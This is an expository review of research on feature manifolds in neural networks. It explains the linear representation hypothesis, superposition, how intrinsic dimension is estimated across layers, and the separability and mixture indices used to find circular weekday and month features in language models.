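# Features on low-dimensional manifolds in deep networks: the evidence and what it means for interpretability

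## What does it mean for a feature to lie on a low-dimensional structure?

A feature manifold is a curve or surface in a neural network's space of internal states, along which the states for one concept are arranged in order. For example, the days of the week may lie around a loop, and the years of a century along a bent line. Most tools in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what trained networks do in terms of their internal parts, were developed around a simpler picture in which each concept has one straight direction. Researchers have since found loops, curves and surfaces in language models, image models and toy networks. That picture therefore needs at least some revision, though researchers still disagree about how much.

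### Working vocabulary

For each position in the input, each layer of a network produces a list of numbers called an *activation*. A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, or an arrow from the origin to that point. Activations therefore have lengths and directions, and any two have an angle between them.

In a transformer, the architecture behind current large language models, the most studied activation is the *residual stream*. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the stream after a layer as the stream before it plus the outputs of the layer's attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and its feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. A late activation is therefore a sum of contributions from all the earlier components, so it makes sense to ask which part of the sum carries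 which piece of information.

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, such as the text being in Arabic, the current word naming a weekday, or that weekday being Thursday. No one has a fully satisfactory definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) considers three: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, and any property that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to. The paper uses the third but warns against getting attached to it.

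The same paper made *superposition* a standard term. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. In superposition, a network uses these nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Because the directions overlap, one active feature looks like a faint trace of others, an effect called interference.

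Researchers mainly use four tools. A *probe* is a small model, usually linear, trained to predict a property from activations. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels. It is trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large learned dictionary, and researchers hope each direction will stand for one feature. Neither tool shows that the network uses what it finds. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that probes detect correlations in activations, not causal variables. *Activation patching* tests for causes by replacing part of an activation with its value from another input and checking whether the output changes to match. *Steering* also alters an activation mid-run, but to change the output in some chosen way. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a post from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes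 the usual way to make a "truthfulness" vector, which is to average the activations for several true statements and subtract the average for similar false ones.

### Two claims in one hypothesis

Subtracting one average from another yields a direction, so the recipe works best if truthfulness *is* a direction. Under the more general *linear representation hypothesis*, each feature has its own direction in activation space, and an activation is a sparse sum of those directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. Elhage and colleagues expected this because a layer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix of weights, so a neuron can pick out a feature that lies along one direction in a single step. Retrieving a feature stored some other way takes more layers, which they thought would generally be inefficient.

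That statement makes two claims, one about size and one about arithmetic. The size claim is that every feature is one-dimensional, a line along which only strength varies. The arithmetic claim is that features combine by addition, and that a stronger feature is a longer vector pointing the same way. Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, conceded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that its definition had conflated the two. He was responding to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024), which reported that weekdays and months are arranged in circles inside the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Olah proposed to keep the word "linear" for the arithmetic claim. If addition and scaling fail, he wrote, "it's back to the drawing board", but he was fairly relaxed about the size claim, because most interpretability work would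 carry over with little change if multi-dimensional features exist.

Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a weak form of the hypothesis, that some features are directions, from a strong form, that all features are. Smith, then an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, thought the weak form was well supported but the strong form was speculative, because a long list of linear features is no evidence about features not on the list. Smith later wished the title had said "is wrong" instead of "could be wrong".

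The weak form, by contrast, is almost impossible to refute. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that a linear encoding of one feature in one model is little evidence about other features or models. They counted 16 papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by the end of 2023 and 612 by December 2025, and much of this literature assumes the hypothesis to justify linear tools. Whether a representation counts as linear also depends on which features one chooses, as an example in their survey shows. In OthelloGPT, a small model trained on records of Othello games, linear probes for black and white stones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, which looks like evidence against linearity, but linear probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%.

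### Seven weekdays on a circle

A small example shows what changes when a feature gets a second dimension. Number the days from Monday (j = 0) to Sunday (j = 6) and give day j the vector

vⱼ = (cos 2πj/7, sin 2πj/7).

Seven points lie on a circle of radius 1, about 51 degrees apart. One number, the angle, locates a point on the circle, so the circle's *intrinsic dimension* is 1. The *embedding dimension* is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the structure. Here it is 2, because the seven points fit in a plane but not on a straight line.

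The dot product of two days' vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, vⱼ · vₖ = cos(2π(j − k)/7). It is 1 when the days match, 0.62 when they are neighbours, and negative for every other pair. A neuron with input weights v₃ and a threshold of 0.8 therefore responds only to Thursday. A linear probe for Thursday would succeed without showing that Thursday lies on a circle.

A linear readout with a threshold cuts the circle along a straight line, so it can only separate a run of consecutive days from the rest. It can separate the weekend from the working week, for example, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days.

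A loop can get around this by bending into more dimensions while its intrinsic dimension stays at 1. Suppose the loop also runs around a second plane at double speed, so that the day at angle θ sits at (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ), divided by √2 to keep each vector's length at 1. Adding a third plane at triple speed brings the total to six dimensions. The dot products between days are then as follows.

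| Days apart | 2 dimensions | 4 dimensions | 6 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.20 | −0.17 |
| 2 | −0.22 | −0.56 | −0.17 |
| 3 | −0.90 | −0.14 | −0.17 |

In four dimensions, neighbouring days are much easier to tell apart. In six, a linear readout can separate any group of days, such as Monday, Wednesday and Friday, from the others. But every pair of different days then has the same dot product, so the arrangement of the seven points no longer reflects which days are neighbours. Telling values apart trades off against keeping similar values close, and a flat circle is only one possible compromise.

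At least one real weekday loop isn't flat either. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) took weekday and month representations from layer 8 of Mistral 7B, which look like circles in a two-dimensional plot. When they added a third axis, they found that the loops also vary along it. As in the example above, they explain that the curve must pass through more dimensions when the next layer has to read off more functions of a value by dot product. For a quantity between 0 and 1, their construction makes every polynomial up to degree p readable with a curve that spans p + 2 dimensions. Olah had similarly warned in the Anthropic note against dismissing the rest as noise when the first few axes show a clean shape, because the rest may be what gets the distances right.

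### What the circle breaks, and what it leaves alone

The weekday circle contradicts the claim that every feature is one-dimensional, because no single line contains it, however the axes are rotated. It is still consistent with features adding and scaling. The circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace, so its vectors can be added to other features just as vectors from a line can. Doubling the length of Thursday's vector doesn't change which day it represents. Olah calls the set of all such rescalings of one point a ray, and describes a multi-dimensional feature as something like an infinite, continuous family of one-dimensional features, with one ray for each value. The Thursday probe works because Thursday has its own ray.

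Engels and colleagues similarly describe their circles as linear in that a low-dimensional linear subspace contains them, but non-linear in that this subspace has more than one dimension. They also have a formal test for whether a two-dimensional feature is really a pair of one-dimensional ones. Lee and colleagues list the same circles as counterexamples to the strong form of the hypothesis. Both sides accept the geometry but disagree about what "linear direction" covers.

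*Onion representations* are a more serious departure. Csordás, Manning and colleagues found them in small recurrent networks trained to repeat a list of tokens (*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, 2024). These networks read a sequence one item at a time into a single running state. A token's direction gives its identity, and its magnitude gives its position in the list. Lengthening a vector therefore moves the token to another position, whereas under Olah's definition it would only intensify a feature. The positions are nested like the layers of an onion, and any direction crosses several of them, so no position has a linear subspace to itself.

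### Many concepts at once

A real activation carries much more than a weekday. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, write the general case as an *additive mixture of manifolds*:

x = Σ fᵢ(mᵢ), with the sum running over the few concepts i that are active in the input.

In this formula, x is the activation, mᵢ is a point on the curve or surface for concept i, and fᵢ is the map that places that point in activation space. If every manifold is a ray, each term reduces to a fixed direction times a strength, and the formula becomes the linear representation hypothesis. In general, manifold i has an intrinsic dimension dᵢ and an embedding dimension kᵢ. Superposition begins when the kᵢ add up to more than the number of dimensions the network has.

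A French sentence about Thursday might have the activation x = v₃ + 2w, where v₃ is now Thursday's point in the weekday plane, w is a unit vector for "French" and 2 is the strength of the French feature. If w is perpendicular to the weekday plane, the Thursday neuron still reads exactly 1. In superposition, w is only nearly perpendicular. If its dot product with any unit vector in the plane is at most 0.05 in absolute value, every reading shifts by at most 0.1. Thursday then stays at 0.9 or above and its neighbours stay below 0.73, so the threshold of 0.8 still separates them. Engels and colleagues include this condition in their version of the superposition hypothesis, which requires whole subspaces, not just single directions, to be nearly perpendicular to one another.

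Modell and colleagues write the sum slightly differently, splitting each term into a strength and a unit vector. This separates how much the text is about weekdays from which weekday it is about. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) keeps one term for the concept under study and combines the rest into a leftover term, so an experimenter studying weekdays doesn't need to list every other concept in the network.

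All these versions assume additivity, which could fail. For example, if the weekday loop changed shape with the language of the sentence, no such sum would fit. Bhalla and colleagues use their formula because it is precise enough to prove things about, and they then check how far the results carry over to real models. They say explicitly that they do not claim networks obey it.

### What "manifold" refers to

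In machine learning, the word "manifold" usually describes data. The hypothesis is that natural photographs lie near a low-dimensional surface in the space of all possible pixel grids, nearly all of which look like static. Some researchers apply the word to a whole layer, meaning that its activations over all inputs stay close to a set with far fewer dimensions than the layer has. More narrowly, a feature manifold is the low-dimensional shape that activations trace out as one concept varies and the rest of the input stays as constant as possible.

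The data claim supports the layer claim, because a smooth function cannot raise the intrinsic dimension of the data it acts on. Neither claim determines how a layer represents individual concepts. A layer could hold ten independent circles like the weekday one, in ten perpendicular planes, all active at once. Each concept would have intrinsic dimension 1, while the layer's activations as a whole would fill a ten-dimensional surface in twenty-dimensional space. Conversely, a layer's activations could have low intrinsic dimension without the values of any concept being arranged in a meaningful order.

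Even in its narrow sense, "manifold" implies more than most experiments show. In mathematics, a manifold is continuous, and any small enough patch of it looks like a piece of flat space. Experiments produce only a finite set of points, such as seven for the days of the week. Olah suggested that if the network placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence of a continuous representation, which might justify drawing the circle through those points. Bhalla and colleagues, in a footnote, call the term "partly convention" and "partly hope". They use it empirically to mean a curved, low-dimensional structure on which representations appear to lie. They take the strict definition as a working assumption and leave open whether real representations satisfy it.

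## Do a network's activations as a whole occupy few dimensions?

The *manifold hypothesis* holds that data lie near a low-dimensional surface. Researchers had worked with this idea for decades before they measured the dimension of activations in network layers. The surface often has a physical cause. Photographs of one object may have millions of pixels, but if only the lamp and the camera move, a few numbers are enough to tell the photographs apart.

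The hypothesis is hard to test because a curve that can bend freely can pass through any finite set of points. In *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013) therefore limit how large and how sharply bent the surface may be. They test whether some surface of dimension d, with volume at most V and *reach* at least τ, has a mean squared distance from the data of about ε or less. The reach is the largest distance such that every point closer than that to the surface has a single closest point on it. A circle of radius 1 has reach 1, because its centre is equally far from every point on it. A surface that bends sharply or almost touches itself has a small reach.

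A "yes" from their algorithm means that a manifold fits the data within somewhat looser limits than those specified, and a "no" means that none fits within somewhat tighter ones. The number of samples the algorithm needs doesn't depend on the dimension of the surrounding space, but it does grow with 1/τᵈ, so halving the reach of a ten-dimensional surface multiplies that term by 1,024. The bound on computing time is exponential in the number of samples. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, add that the paper leaves out the values of key constants, so nobody can run the test as it stands. Most work on neural networks skips the test, assumes that there is a manifold, and estimates its dimension.

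### Estimating dimension from two neighbours

The usual tool is TwoNN, which Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, built from the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbours. Call these r₁ and r₂, and assume that the density of points is constant out to the second neighbour. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius r₂. A ball's volume in d dimensions grows as the d-th power of its radius, so the chance that the nearest neighbour lies within r₂/x of the centre is x⁻ᵈ. Those are exactly the cases in which the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ exceeds x, which gives

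P(μ > x) = x⁻ᵈ for x ≥ 1.

The density has cancelled out. The logarithm of μ follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/d, so the average logarithm over N points estimates 1/d, and

d ≈ N / Σ ln μᵢ.

If four points have ratios of 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5, the logarithms of those ratios are 0.095, 0.182, 0.262 and 0.405. They add up to 0.945, so the estimate is 4/0.945, or about 4.2. The statistical error is roughly half the estimate with four points, and would be about 1% of it with 10,000 if the assumptions held.

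Instead of using this formula, Facco and colleagues fit a straight line to the distribution of the ratios. They drop the largest 10% of the ratios because a few outliers can tilt the line. They estimated a dimension of 2.01 from 2,500 points on a Swiss roll, which is a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, and it would need three of them for the same roll. PCA measures embedding dimension, so it gives a larger number than TwoNN for any surface that bends into extra dimensions.

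Most of TwoNN's weaknesses are related to sample size. Facco and colleagues scattered points over a flat plane and added faint noise in 20 other directions. With about 1,000 points, the estimate was 2. With many more, neighbours were so close together that noise made up much of the distance between them, and the estimate rose. With very few points, it fell towards 1, since any two points lie on a line. They suggest repeating the estimate on smaller and smaller subsamples and looking for a range where it stays constant. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) introduced Gride, which keeps all the points and compares the distances to farther neighbours, such as the 32nd and the 64th. Using farther neighbours reduces the effect of noise, but at large distances the curvature of the surface starts to distort the estimate.

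TwoNN's estimate is also less reliable in high dimensions, where it depends on tiny differences between distances. In d dimensions, half of its distance ratios lie below 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 for two dimensions, 1.035 for twenty and 1.0035 for two hundred. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) showed that TwoNN and related estimators fall further below the true value as the dimension grows, so researchers usually treat these estimates as lower bounds.

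### Profiles across layers

In 2019 Ansuini and colleagues applied TwoNN to each layer of several image classifiers. The estimated dimension rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones, a shape they called a hunchback. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) reports that their estimate for the final feature layer was at most a tenth of the number of units in that layer, and that networks with lower final estimates were more accurate on test images. When the researchers trained a network on wrong labels, the last layer's estimate fell at first, then rose as the network began to overfit.

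*The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar early peak in transformers for proteins (the ESM-2 family) and images (Image GPT). In the protein models, the estimated dimension then dropped to between 5 and 7 and stayed there for more than half of the layers. An earlier study had obtained an estimate of 6 to 12 by comparing protein sequences directly, without a network. This agreement is some of the better evidence that these estimates reflect something about the data.

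In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) tested five language models of 6.5 to 8 billion parameters (OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral). They took 20-token passages from three collections of text, kept the activation at the last token, and used Gride to estimate the dimension of these activations in batches of 10,000. In four of the models, the estimate began to peak around layer 6 or 7 of 32, and the peak was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, the peak ran from about layer 17 to 23. The peak depends on training and on the text making sense, since untrained models had no peak and the estimate stayed low in every layer when the words were shuffled.

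Newer measurements mostly agree. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) reproduced the mid-layer peak with 50,000 Wikipedia passages of 100 words each, and also found a second peak near the output in OLMo, Pythia and Qwen. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reported similar ranges for synthetic and real-world tasks. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) found almost the same peak value across six smaller models.

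| Models | Numbers per activation | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 35M to 3B parameters (Valeriani and colleagues) | 480 to 2,560 | 20 to 32 at the peak, then 5 to 7 |
| Image GPT, 76M to 1.4B (Valeriani and colleagues) | 512 in the smallest | 25 to 32 at the peak, then about 22 |
| Five language models, 6.5B to 8B (Cheng and colleagues) | 4,096 | of order 10 |
| Range of language models (*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*) | 768 to 4,096 | mostly 5 to 38 |
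| GPT-2, OPT and Pythia, 124M to 1.5B (Mabrok) | 768 to 2,048 | 19 to 22 at the peak |

Taken at face value, the estimates imply that the activations occupy at most a few dozen dimensions, in spaces of hundreds or thousands. The estimates don't grow in proportion to layer width, and in Mabrok's models they hardly grow at all.

### What the estimates measure

A network's layers cannot raise the intrinsic dimension of their input, so the rising half of the hunchback should be impossible. Schulte and Rügamer prove this limit for Lipschitz maps, which stretch the distance between two points by at most some fixed factor. Nearly all the building blocks of a network are Lipschitz. Yet when Schulte and Rügamer ran Gride on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, the estimates rose in the early layers as usual. A constant bias can't explain this, since it wouldn't change whether the estimates rise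 or fall between layers.

For language models, the strict definition gives an even odder answer of zero dimensions. A finite vocabulary yields only countably many texts, so a layer can produce only countably many activations, and a countable set of points has dimension zero.

Schulte and Rügamer found that the estimates rise because near and far neighbours move away by similar amounts in the early layers, which pushes the ratio of their distances towards 1. If a point's two nearest neighbours are at distances 10 and 11 and both move away by 10, the ratio drops from 1.10 to 1.05 and the dimension implied by the formula roughly doubles. The number of units per layer can't explain the rise, because it is 4,096 throughout these models, and the average angle between activations barely changes. The estimates do closely follow an entropy that measures how evenly the variance is spread over linear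 directions. Schulte and Rügamer suggest reading the profiles as a measure of that spread.

The profiles are still meaningful, because the theorem concerns dimension in the limit of vanishing distances, whereas Facco and colleagues wanted to count the directions along which data vary appreciably. A long, very thin strip of paper is strictly two-dimensional, but an estimator whose neighbours are further apart than the strip is wide will return about 1. A layer that stretches the strip sideways a thousandfold raises the estimate to 2, and it is still a Lipschitz map. A rising profile can reflect a real change of this sort, but nobody can read "the dimension of the manifold at layer 12" off it without also stating a scale.

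The choice of text affects the result too. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, compared nouns with prepositions in Qwen3-8B, using 10,000 activations for each class and Gride with neighbours up to the 128th. Nouns had the higher estimated dimension in nearly every layer, as one might expect from their greater variety of meaning. When they limited each class to 25 different words, with 400 occurrences of each, prepositions had the higher estimate.

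The explanation is that activations for the same word in different contexts tend to cluster together. If each word occurs m times, a neighbourhood of fewer than m points can stay inside one word's cluster, and the estimate describes how that word's activations vary with context. A much larger neighbourhood includes other words, and the estimate describes the vocabulary. Osman and colleagues predicted that the change from one to the other begins when the neighbourhood size equals m and ends at 2m. Their experiments with 1 to 10,000 different nouns in Qwen3-8B confirmed this prediction, which has no fitted parameters, and the other models they tried showed the same pattern.

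The unmatched comparison included over 2,600 different nouns, each occurring about four times, but only about 43 prepositions, each occurring about 230 times. At a neighbourhood size of 128, the noun estimate therefore mostly reflected differences between words, while the preposition estimate mostly reflected differences between contexts, so the two weren't comparable. This objection applies less to Cheng and colleagues' shuffled-text result, because shuffling a text doesn't change its word frequencies.

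### Evidence against a single smooth manifold

A dimension estimator returns a number for any cloud of points, whether or not the cloud is a manifold. Robinson and colleagues built a test that can reject the hypothesis that the points lie on a manifold. They applied it to token embeddings, the vectors a language model looks up for each token before its first layer processes context.

The test counts how many other tokens lie within radius r of a given token and plots that count against r on logarithmic axes. On a manifold, the plot should be a straight line whose slope is the dimension, as long as r is below the reach. A significant bend in the line rules out a manifold of that reach. Real data might be a manifold with some thickness, like the strip of paper, so a second test checks for a looser structure called a fibre bundle. In a fibre bundle, the slope may drop as r grows and the thin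 directions stop contributing to it, but it must never rise.

At a significance threshold of 0.001, they rejected the manifold hypothesis at 68 of 50,257 tokens in GPT-2, 54 of 50,254 in Pythia 6.9B, 40 of 32,016 in Mistral 7B and 33 of 32,016 in Llemma 7B, a model for mathematics. They rejected the looser structure at 19 tokens in GPT-2, three in Mistral, one in Llemma and none in Pythia. Several of the tokens that failed these tests, such as "affect" and "monitor", have more than one meaning or grammatical role. Robinson and colleagues think that ambiguity may pinch the space where two regions of meaning meet.

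These counts come to about one token in a thousand, which is also how often an uncorrected test at this threshold would reject by chance. The paper describes its p-values as accounting for multiple testing, and the smallest for GPT-2, about 3 × 10⁻⁸, would be very unlikely to arise by chance among 50,000 tokens. So some irregular spots are probably real, but it is much less clear how common they are.

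Robinson and colleagues also argue that the local dimension varies far too much for the embeddings to form one manifold, which must have the same dimension everywhere. In Mistral, the small-scale dimension estimates for the middle half of the tokens ranged from 9 to 220. But the test depends on a reach that they judged by eye from a sample of plots. If the true reach is smaller, the embeddings could still form a manifold, though it would bend so sharply that interpolating between tokens would be unreliable.

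Researchers disagree about whether the irregularities continue beyond the embedding table. Mabrok accepts the result for the table itself but proposes that later layers organise activations onto a smooth manifold. His evidence is low curvature estimates and the agreement of two dimension estimators from layer 1 onwards. The agreement is weak evidence, because both estimators use nearest-neighbour distances and would return a dimension even for points that didn't lie on a manifold. Robinson and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a "generic" transformer carries the irregularities through to its output. "Generic" means nearly all transformers in a mathematical sense, and training may well produce exceptions. No one has yet settled the question by running their test on the contextual activations of a large model.

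Another response is to drop the assumption of one manifold. *Heuristic Framework for Multi-Scale Testing of the Multi-Manifold Hypothesis* (2018) adopted the view that real data are more likely to fit a set of manifolds than a single one. Schulte and Rügamer describe evidence for this from Brown and colleagues (2023), who found that images from different classes seem to lie on disconnected pieces whose estimated dimensions differ by class. The tight same-word clusters that Osman and colleagues found in early and middle layers suggest something similar for language, although clusters alone don't prove that the pieces are separate.

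If the data do form such a union, a single number for the whole layer can be badly misleading. Suppose half the points lie on a two-dimensional piece and half on a distant ten-dimensional one. The average of ln μ is then ½ × ½ + ½ × 1/10 = 0.3, and the formula gives 3.3, which is the dimension of neither piece. Estimating each piece separately avoids this averaging but doesn't remove the conflict with theory. When Schulte and Rügamer ran the estimate on single ImageNet classes in the image classifier ResNet-34, it still rose across layers.

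### What an interpreter can do with the number

Even if a layer has an intrinsic dimension of about 20, that number doesn't identify any directions to inspect or the concepts that the 20 coordinates represent.

The intrinsic dimension also doesn't show whether features are straight or curved. An ideal estimator returns 20 for both twenty straight features that vary independently in strength and twenty independent circles. PCA would distinguish the two cases, because the circles span 40 linear dimensions. A large gap between PCA and TwoNN can therefore suggest curvature, but it doesn't establish it.

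But the linear representation hypothesis predicts such a gap as well. Imagine 1,000 straight features in superposition, of which any one input activates 20. Each activation lies on a flat 20-dimensional piece, while all the pieces together spread across the whole space. This is a union of manifolds with no curve anywhere in it. (A sample of 10,000 activations would hardly ever include two with the same 20 active features, so TwoNN might not return 20 in practice, which makes the comparison harder still to read.)

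The profiles are more useful for deciding which layers to examine, which doesn't require the estimate to be a true dimension. In Image GPT, Valeriani and colleagues found that images of the same class were most often neighbours around the dip after the first peak, so the dip can be used to find good layers for classification without labels. In language models, however, Cheng and colleagues found that activations first became useful for syntactic and semantic probing tasks at the peak itself. A rule for choosing layers in one kind of model therefore needs checking before it is used in another.

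## When is a two-dimensional feature more than two one-dimensional ones?

The dimension of a whole layer can't show whether any particular concept is curved, so researchers have to test candidate features one at a time. But every vector in a plane is the sum of two perpendicular vectors, so one can always describe the weekday circle as one feature for the cosine and another for the sine. Olah accepted in Anthropic's note that one can probably break any multi-dimensional feature into one-dimensional ones, and asked when the multi-dimensional description is more natural. Engels and colleagues, whose paper he was answering, had proposed that a two-dimensional feature is more than two one-dimensional ones if no choice of axes separates it statistically into two.

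### Two ways for a feature to come apart

Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function that assigns a short list of numbers to some inputs. The feature is active only on those inputs. A weekday feature, for example, might assign two numbers to every token that names a day. Over a large body of text, these pairs form a cloud of points in the plane.

A feature is *reducible* if some rotation and shift of the cloud lets its coordinates divide into two groups, a and b, that meet at least one of these conditions:

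- The feature is *separable*, meaning that a and b are statistically independent: p(a, b) = p(a) p(b).
- The feature is a *mixture*, meaning that b is exactly zero on some fraction w of the inputs, and those points don't overlap with the others: p(a, b) = w p(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) q(a, b). Here δ(b) puts all its weight on b = 0, and q describes the remaining inputs.

If no rotation and shift achieves either, the feature is *irreducible*.

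Latitude and longitude are their example of a separable feature. The two numbers always occur together, but they are separate facts. Breed of dog is their example of a mixture. If each breed has its own axis, a text about a beagle has a positive beagle coordinate and zero for every other breed, so the "breed" feature is a collection of features, only one of which is active at a time.

A circular feature can't be split into two independent one-dimensional features, or into two that are active on different inputs. Knowing a point's horizontal coordinate narrows its vertical coordinate to at most two values, so the coordinates aren't independent, and this holds for every choice of axes. A straight line crosses a circle at no more than two points, so each coordinate is zero at no more than two points, too few to make up a noticeable share of the inputs.

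The strict definition is too sensitive to small details of real data. Latitude and longitude are the standard example of a separable feature, but they narrowly fail the test because nearly every town south of 50° S is in South America, so latitude carries some information about longitude. The weekday circle should count as a single two-dimensional feature, but if each day is a single exact point, the line through Monday and Tuesday contains two-sevenths of the data, which makes the circle a mixture. Engels and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no conditions with two scores.

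### Scoring a cloud of points

The *separability index* is the least mutual information between the two groups of coordinates over all rotations:

S(f) = min I(a; b), where I(a; b) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))].

Mutual information measures how much you can learn about one coordinate from the other, and it is zero when they are independent. A rotation in two dimensions is a single angle, so Engels and colleagues try 1,000 angles, estimate the mutual information at each by sorting the points into a 40-by-40 grid, and take the lowest value as the index. A high index therefore means that the feature is hard to separate into two one-dimensional ones.

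The *ε-mixture index* is the largest share of the points that fits inside a thin, straight band:

M_ε(f) = max over v and c of P( |v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²] ).

The vector v sets the band's orientation and c sets its position. With ε = 0.1, the band extends on each side of its centre line by a tenth of the points' root-mean-square distance from that line. Engels and colleagues find the best band by gradient descent. A high index means the feature looks like a mixture. *Notes on Geometry Papers*, a page of reading notes on this literature, gives the example of a supposed two-dimensional feature that uses its first axis on 60% of its tokens and its second on the remaining 40%. A band along the first axis captures 60% of the points, so the index is about 0.6.

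Idealised clouds, whose scores can be worked out by hand, show why one index isn't enough.

| Cloud of points | Separability index (bits) | Mixture index (ε = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent Gaussian coordinates | 0 | 0.08 |
| Three equally common dog breeds, one axis each | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Seven equally common weekdays at exact points on a circle | 1.95 | 0.29 |
| An evenly filled circle | no finite limit as the grid gets finer | 0.22 |

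The Gaussian cloud has the lowest mixture index in the table but is completely separable. The dog breeds are not separable, but two of the three always fit in one band. Only the two circles do well on both scores, and the filled circle does slightly better than the seven points. Engels and colleagues likewise note that a continuous representation would lower the mixture index further.

Neither index uses the labels. If the points for Monday and Thursday swapped places, both scores would stay the same, so a good score is no evidence that the days are in calendar order. The evidence for the order comes from the plots.

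### The superposition hypothesis, revised

With irreducibility defined, Engels and colleagues could restate the superposition hypothesis. In the one-dimensional version, which they paraphrase from Elhage and colleagues, an activation x for the input text t is

x = Σ vᵢ fᵢ(t).

Each vᵢ is a feature's direction, and fᵢ(t) is its strength. The multi-dimensional version is

x = Σ Vᵢ fᵢ(t).

Here fᵢ(t) is a short list of numbers that forms an irreducible feature. The columns of the matrix Vᵢ span that feature's subspace, which must be nearly perpendicular to the other features' subspaces.

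The new version of the hypothesis is stricter because it requires "cosine of the weekday" and "sine of the weekday", which constrain each other, to be one feature. The old version allows them as two because it doesn't restrict how features depend on each other. A separate feature for each day fits the old version less well, because its features must have nearly perpendicular directions and neighbouring days on a flat circle have a dot product of 0.62.

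An activation space can hold fewer features when each has more dimensions. Engels and colleagues prove that the number of nearly perpendicular subspaces still grows exponentially with the dimension of the activation, but in their lower bound the exponent is divided by the square of the features' dimension. By that bound, a space guaranteed to hold a million one-dimensional features is guaranteed to hold only about 16 two-dimensional ones. Their upper bound is exponentially higher, so the actual loss of capacity could be much smaller. If the lower bound is nearly tight, training would strongly favor fitting each feature into as few dimensions as possible.

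### Searching a dictionary for circles

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to search for irreducible features without choosing the concepts in advance. Training penalises an SAE for each dictionary direction it uses on an input. If it had only two directions for the weekday plane, it would need both for almost every day. With many directions spread around the circle, it can reconstruct each day from a few nearby ones. An SAE with enough capacity should therefore learn a group of similar directions for each circle, and researchers can look for these groups.

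The first check used artificial data, in which every point came from one of two circles in perpendicular planes. The SAE had 64 directions, and almost all of those in use lay in one plane or the other. Grouping them by angle recovered both circles almost exactly.

For language models, the procedure has three steps:

1. Group the SAE's directions by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two directions after scaling both to length 1.
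2. Take one group and rebuild each activation from that group alone, ignoring inputs on which none of its directions is active.
3. Apply PCA to the rebuilt activations and compute both indices in the planes of components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5. The averages are the group's scores.

In GPT-2 small, they sorted about 25,000 directions from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters. Three clusters contained circles, one with the weekdays in order, one with the months and one with the years of the twentieth century. When they ranked all the clusters by S × (1 − M), where S is the separability index and M is the mixture index, the weekdays came 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th. These scores are unusual. According to *Notes on Geometry Papers*, most GPT-2 clusters have a separability index below 0.2 and a mixture index above 0.4. The ranking depends somewhat on the formula, and the months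 fell to 105th when the two indices were combined another way.

The weekday and month circles appeared again in layer 8 of Mistral 7B, in a search of about 2,700 clusters from a dictionary of 65,536 directions. On these circles, "weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" lay between December and January.

The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first was an "intensity" axis, and the circle's radius grew along it, so the full shape is closer to a cone. Each day is one of Olah's rays, starting at the tip of the cone, and the circle is a cross-section. Because of the cone, only one of the four planes shows the circle face-on, so averaging the score across them dilutes the evidence.

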